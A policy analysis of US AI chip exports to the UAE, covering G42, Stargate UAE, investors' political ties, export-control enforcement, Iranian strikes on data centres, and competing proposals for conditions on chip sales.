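OpenAI made Stargate UAE the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme it launched in 2025 to spread what it calls "democratic AI". OpenAI says this includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. The label is defensible for the product, since OpenAI sets the rules for its own models and may give Emiratis a freer tool than a state-run alternative. But it describes the partner poorly, and OpenAI's rules would not bind G42's use of other models on its own chips.

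In a 2025 staff memo that leaked to Wired, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies. But he was willing to seek Gulf investment, while admitting that it would probably enrich dictators and that the prospect of further funding could give investors "soft power" over the company.

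MGX, a fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, co-led an Anthropic funding round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, so it now has stakes in three of the leading American developers. Accepting the money exposes Anthropic to the influence that Amodei described, though it does not refute his case against Gulf training clusters.

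### The Trump family's financial ties

Sheikh Tahnoun also has business ties to President Trump's family. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, entities linked to the sheikh bought 49% of the family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, according to Il Foglio. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars and notes that the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, co-founded the company.

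Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee have compiled a timeline of American decisions that favoured the UAE. In May 2025, less than a week after the deal in which MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to invest in Binance, the Treasury announced faster approval for some foreign investors, which the UAE had lobbied for. Five days later the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The July 2026 rule also benefits approved companies by reducing their mandatory filings with the committee that screens foreign investment in American businesses, as Egan and colleagues point out.

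The White House has responded to such criticism by saying that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. Such a trust can keep him out of business decisions, but his family still profits from them. When asked in February about the 49% stake, Helberg said that the United States wants to export AI chips, so critics were wrong to assume that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had.

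The November 2025 approvals partly support Helberg, since Humain received the same limit as G42 on the same day. The July rule is harder to explain as general export policy, because it gave G42 access that Humain did not get and promised favourable treatment to MGX by name. The UAE's help in the war with Iran is another possible reason for the rule. The timeline shows a serious conflict of interest but cannot prove that the money changed any decision, and TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

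### BIS and the bills in Congress

As the US relies less on advance licensing, enforcement depends more on officials who check chips and users on site. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 for controls on all kinds of goods worldwide. Its chief has said that enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). An inspector who could count the racks for 35,000 chips in a day would need about fifty working days to count those for 1.75 million, and more time to check customer records.

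Past allegations make these checks more important. Il Foglio, citing the Financial Times, reports that US intelligence, in a 2022 assessment, accused G42 of passing technology to Huawei that later improved Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory".

In November 2026, lawmakers called for new chip export limits and for oversight of how the Commerce Department handles them (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). The scandal at Nvidia had strengthened their case. Hancock lists three of the bills they want to attach to the annual defence act: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

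*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills to the defence act. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval the bills needed to be attached. The leaders had not yet released the act's text, and Congress had not passed it. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain.

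The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would not by itself stop sales to G42 unless the final text counted the UAE among those countries. The Chip Security Act could affect G42 more directly because it would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, but location checks would not reveal whether the chips were being used for surveillance.

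### Iranian strikes on data centres

Iran attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in its retaliation for American and Israeli strikes in 2026. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, Just Security reports. That month, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate UAE in a video, although satellite images suggest that construction there has continued.

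American ownership does not protect a site from missiles, and it may make the site a more attractive target. This danger also matters to the argument about bargaining power, because the UAE's enemies could interrupt an American company's work even if the UAE never would. The attacks raise building costs and are a reason not to put five gigawatts on one campus of about ten square miles. Operators can protect model weights and customers' data by keeping copies abroad, but computing power is much harder to replace, since no company is likely to keep 350,000 spare chips idle in case it loses Stargate UAE.

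## Whether chip access ties the Gulf to American standards

Supporters of chip sales to the UAE argue that American rules will travel with American technology. Their case has four premises:

1. If the United States refuses to sell to the UAE, the UAE will buy from China. Microsoft executives and some Emirati officials argue this.
2. A buyer that wants American chips will accept conditions and change its behaviour to meet them. The Biden administration built its licensing policy on this idea.
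3. Once the UAE has adopted American technology, the cost of switching suppliers will keep it there, an effect known as lock-in. Microsoft makes this claim.
4. The Gulf has electricity to spare and builds data centres faster than the United States can. G42 and Emirati officials say so, and several American cloud companies have shown interest for this reason.

Premises 1 and 2 partly conflict, because if the UAE could easily turn to China, it would have little reason to accept American conditions.

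### Whether the UAE would buy from China

In 2024, while Microsoft waited for licences to ship chips to the UAE, Huawei used the delay as a selling point. A senior Microsoft representative told the CSIS researchers that Huawei was exploiting it "to the extreme", and pointed to the company's top-tier sponsorship of GITEX, a large technology fair in Dubai. An official at the Emirati foreign ministry also described heavy Chinese pressure. Both had an interest in emphasising Chinese competition, since Microsoft wanted its licences and the UAE wanted the chips. But it was believable that the UAE might turn to Chinese suppliers, because it had already done so for its 5G networks.

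Huawei's offers were small. In July 2025 it approached possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about the Ascend 910B, an older AI chip, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025). It had only a few thousand to sell, and The Jerusalem Post reported that nobody in the UAE had shown interest. Huawei was not ready to export its better chip, the 910C, because supply was short, so it offered remote access to a system in China instead, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B in UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025).

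The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, or about 3.9 per Nvidia chip. At that rate, the 500,000 chips a year that the two governments discussed in 2025 would equal 1.95 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's output. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 that November would equal about a sixth of Huawei's output if the approval counted single processors, or about a third if it counted modules of two.

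China could therefore replace G42's first large purchase if it left its own companies short of chips, but it could not fill the planned campus. Supporters' argument is stronger for inference, which often depends on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's per dollar on that measure if it sells for about $20,000. Huawei's worst shortage, of high-speed memory, should ease by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but its chips will probably stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

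For now, if Washington refused to allow chip sales, the UAE would mostly end up with fewer chips. Washington can therefore ask for more in return for access than Microsoft's warning implies. This could change if the American lead shrinks. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that the lead was their main reason for breaking with China in AI.

### The Microsoft agreement

G42 sold its Chinese shareholdings in November 2023, before anyone had obliged it to and five months before Microsoft invested. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classes those sales and the removal of Huawei equipment as voluntary company decisions that went beyond G42's contract with Microsoft. The prospect of getting American chips seems to have been enough to prompt these changes.

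Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement of April 2024 is a contract between Microsoft and G42, though both governments helped shape it. The companies have not released the text. Chavez finds from public reports that G42 agreed to follow US export law, raise its security standards and screen its customers to exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. G42 must also reportedly ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces.

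This is good evidence that access can bring influence, because it gives an American company a remedy that doesn't depend on export licences. But the agreement covers only a small part of what G42 now plans. It appears to apply only to the cloud systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings, and Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE as of October 2025. Microsoft would also have to enforce it against a company it partly owns.

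### G42's safety framework

In February 2025 G42 published a Frontier AI Safety Framework. Developers explain in such documents how they will test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. Twelve companies had published such a document by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

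G42 commits to testing whether its models can help someone develop a biological weapon or help with cyberattacks. It starts with standard benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower than another company's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. Otherwise, it runs deeper tests.

Riskier models need stronger protection, and G42 sets four levels of protection against misuse and four against theft. At the second level against misuse, for example, G42 must monitor use in real time and filter users' requests. At the third level against theft, it must encrypt the model and require more than one person to authorise access.

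A board of four G42 executives, including the general counsel, oversees the framework. G42 also promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a public transparency report. The external reviewers would check whether G42 was following rules that it wrote and can change.

The framework compares well with those of other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%), and the median was 18%. G42 earned the highest mark of any company for promising external audits. However, the scorers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42 write the framework, and they graded written promises, which a company may not keep.

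G42's framework follows a kind of self-regulation that American developers started. Nothing in it shows that G42 published it because of the prospect of getting chips, and it does little to address the main worries about them. It applies to models that G42 develops, but much of the planned compute is for American companies running their own models. It would also miss most surveillance, because a system that transcribes and sorts dissidents' phone calls doesn't need the skills in biology or hacking that the framework covers. Even G42's own models may rarely do well enough in the benchmark comparison to require deeper tests. Technology and business professionals in the UAE told the CSIS researchers that Emirati models performed poorly compared with American ones.

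### Influence without licences

The United States has the most influence over a buyer that is still waiting for its chips. Under the July 2026 rule, G42's new chips no longer come with the security terms of a licence. Just Security notes that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

Supporters can answer that some influence remains. G42's approval is due to expire in April 2027, and the company will want newer chips long after that. Its contract with Microsoft also continues whether or not a shipment needs a licence.

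But the remaining threats are imprecise. An official reviewing a licence could hold up one shipment until G42 explained a suspicious customer. Without that review, BIS would have to threaten all of G42's access, and Chavez points out that withdrawing permission is costly and happens only after the damage is done. He also describes a gradual loss of oversight, which he calls drift. An operator starts with 100,000 licensed processors, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. No single step prompts a new review, yet the site ends up far larger than the one officials assessed. G42 can now install even the first 100,000 processors without a licence review.

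### Whether adoption creates lock-in

Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that, with enough chip approvals, they could "lock" the UAE into American technology. A hospital that stores its records on Microsoft's cloud, builds its software around Microsoft's tools and trains its staff to use them would have to redo much of that work to move to Huawei. Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, would make leaving even harder. They helped make Microsoft's Office programs the business standard.

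Microsoft can win business from customers who need their data stored locally. G42's healthcare company, M42, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples by late 2024, and Emirati law generally requires health data to stay in the country. Microsoft hopes to do the same in other countries. In May 2024 it and G42 announced an initial $1 billion investment in Kenya, including a data centre to run Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in January 2025 that whoever moved first and fastest would probably win the contest with China for such markets.

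CSIS doubts that lock-in would hold a company with as many engineers as G42. Anthropic, for comparison, runs its models on several companies' clouds and has begun using Amazon's own chips. Core42 is building software designed to work on different kinds of chip, which G42 describes as trying to "abstract the silicon away". G42 was already the largest customer of the chip start-up Cerebras and had recently formed a partnership with Qualcomm.

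Both suppliers are American and subject to US export controls, so buying from them reduces G42's dependence on Nvidia but not on Washington. However, software that hides the differences between chips could make it easier to add Chinese ones later.

G42's own history also counts against Microsoft's claim. Its data centres contained equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies, which it removed when it saw a better offer. Supporters cite this as proof that American conditions work, but it also shows that having equipment installed did not stop G42 from switching suppliers. Other Emirati companies avoid choosing between American and Chinese partners. The telecommunications company e& launched a 5G computing platform with Huawei in March 2022, a few months after launching a similar one with Microsoft.

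The claim is more convincing when limited to hospitals, ministries and ordinary businesses, which have fewer engineers than G42 and would find it much harder to switch. If they adopt Microsoft's products, China will struggle to win them over even with slightly better ones.

Even then, relying on an American supplier would not necessarily tie them to American rules. Chavez warns that such projects could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned", with the host government setting its own rules on data and military use. The UAE also wants alternatives. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to its president, said in 2024 that the country was building AI platforms that it would own and control. MGX has since put more money into a data centre near Paris whose main customer is Mistral, a French AI company.

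### Power, speed and cost

The planned campus would use most of the UAE's surplus electricity. The accounting firm PwC forecast that in 2030 the country will be able to generate 26.6 gigawatts and will use 21.2, leaving 5.4 spare, according to CSIS. CSIS calculated that a tenth of this surplus could run about 300,000 H100 chips. Five gigawatts of data centres would use more than 90% of the surplus, unless PwC had already counted some of that demand in its forecast. The UAE could build more power stations, though officials expected a second nuclear plant to take seven to ten years.

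Emirati officials point to their record of building power plants. The UAE built the four nuclear reactors at Barakah, with a combined capacity of 5.3 gigawatts, in just under 12 years. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in the American state of Georgia took 14 years, produce less than half as much power and ran more than $30 billion over budget.

The evidence on data centres is weaker. Khazna planned to build a 100-megawatt site for Microsoft in 15 to 18 months for a reported $272 million, or $2.7 million per megawatt, which CSIS noted would be almost four times cheaper than the global average. But Khazna's chief executive gave an average of $8–12 million per megawatt for a group of new sites, about the same as the American average of $10–11 million. The lower figure may leave out part of the work, so it is poor evidence of a large cost advantage.

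The UAE's advantage in speed also looks small in a later economic model reported in Just Security. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. The model then adds a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. On those assumptions, connection in the UAE takes 28 months, and expected returns probably fall below those in the United States. G42's chief executive has estimated that data centres and their power supply cost $45 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the insurance would cost $225 million a year for each gigawatt.

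Supporters can fairly reply that a model of a 100-megawatt site may understate the benefit of a much larger one, because few places in the United States can quickly supply a gigawatt of power. Nearly all of the leading American cloud and AI companies that spoke to the CSIS researchers said they would find the UAE at least as attractive as the United States for projects of that size if licences came quickly. They said this before Iranian strikes knocked Amazon's data centres in the region offline.

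The extra electricity also helps only if there are chips to use it. If American companies are short of chips, as some critics of the sales argue, a data centre in Abu Dhabi moves computing power abroad without adding to the total.

### What the United States should do

Several think tanks that worry about these exports would still allow some. They disagree about how many chips to send, on what conditions, and whether the conditions should be met before the chips are sent.

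| Proposal | Scale | Conditions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2025 | Support Microsoft-led projects; be cautious about G42's wider plans | State clearly what security is necessary; question what other Emirati companies are doing about China | Start with modest clusters |
| Janet Egan, Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 2025 | Sell partners less than frontier-level compute | Safeguards to stop the Gulf overtaking the United States in compute | Keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies |
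| Chavez, CSET, 2025 | Review projects again as they grow | A government agreement, audits and inspections, and company contracts | Put basic safeguards in place quickly, then add to them |
| Trump administration, July 2026 | No limit on G42's purchases | General export law; G42 to become a US company | Access first |

CSIS distinguishes projects by who runs them. Microsoft can answer to American regulators for its own sites, but G42 told CSIS that it wanted to build 10 to 100 times more capacity than the Microsoft deal included. CSIS also warned that the UAE could become a competitor if it had enough American chips and talent.

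In *Global Compute and National Security*, Janet Egan (2025) is more willing to sell. She argues that restrictions alone will push other countries towards alternative suppliers, and she supports the Gulf partnerships if they come with safeguards. She would treat Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the Gulf, as trusted partners for frontier work. This division would be hard to enforce by regulating use, because the same chips can train a model or run one. Enforcing it would probably require a limit on the size of each site, or a delay before the newest chips go abroad. One G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that he would support a delay, and gave six months as an example.

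Chavez, who once led US public policy at Microsoft, cares more about who can inspect a site than about where training happens. He proposes that governments agree on the purpose and size of each project. Large or risky sites would have to join a US programme, so far voluntary, that approves data centres in advance if they accept audits, inspections and reporting requirements. Contracts like Microsoft's would govern daily operations. He also wants BIS to hire more specialists, and warns that a perfect system would be useless if it arrived after Chinese companies had taken the market.

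The Trump administration also wants to spread American technology before China can spread its own. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has spoken of a "duty to promote American technological leadership" as well as protect it. In 2025 the administration set up a programme to export chips, cloud services and models together, and in its AI plan it called for strong enforcement of export controls. Chavez found that neither the plan nor the executive order behind the programme made any agency responsible for monitoring the exported systems once they were running.

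Unlike all three think-tank proposals, the July 2026 rule gives G42 unlimited chip access before the company has met the condition on its nationality. Just Security sharply criticizes the rule but still sees a case for AI ties with the Gulf, because the region has cheap energy and is willing to invest. It objects that Washington gave up control over compute in return for very little, and it expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment.
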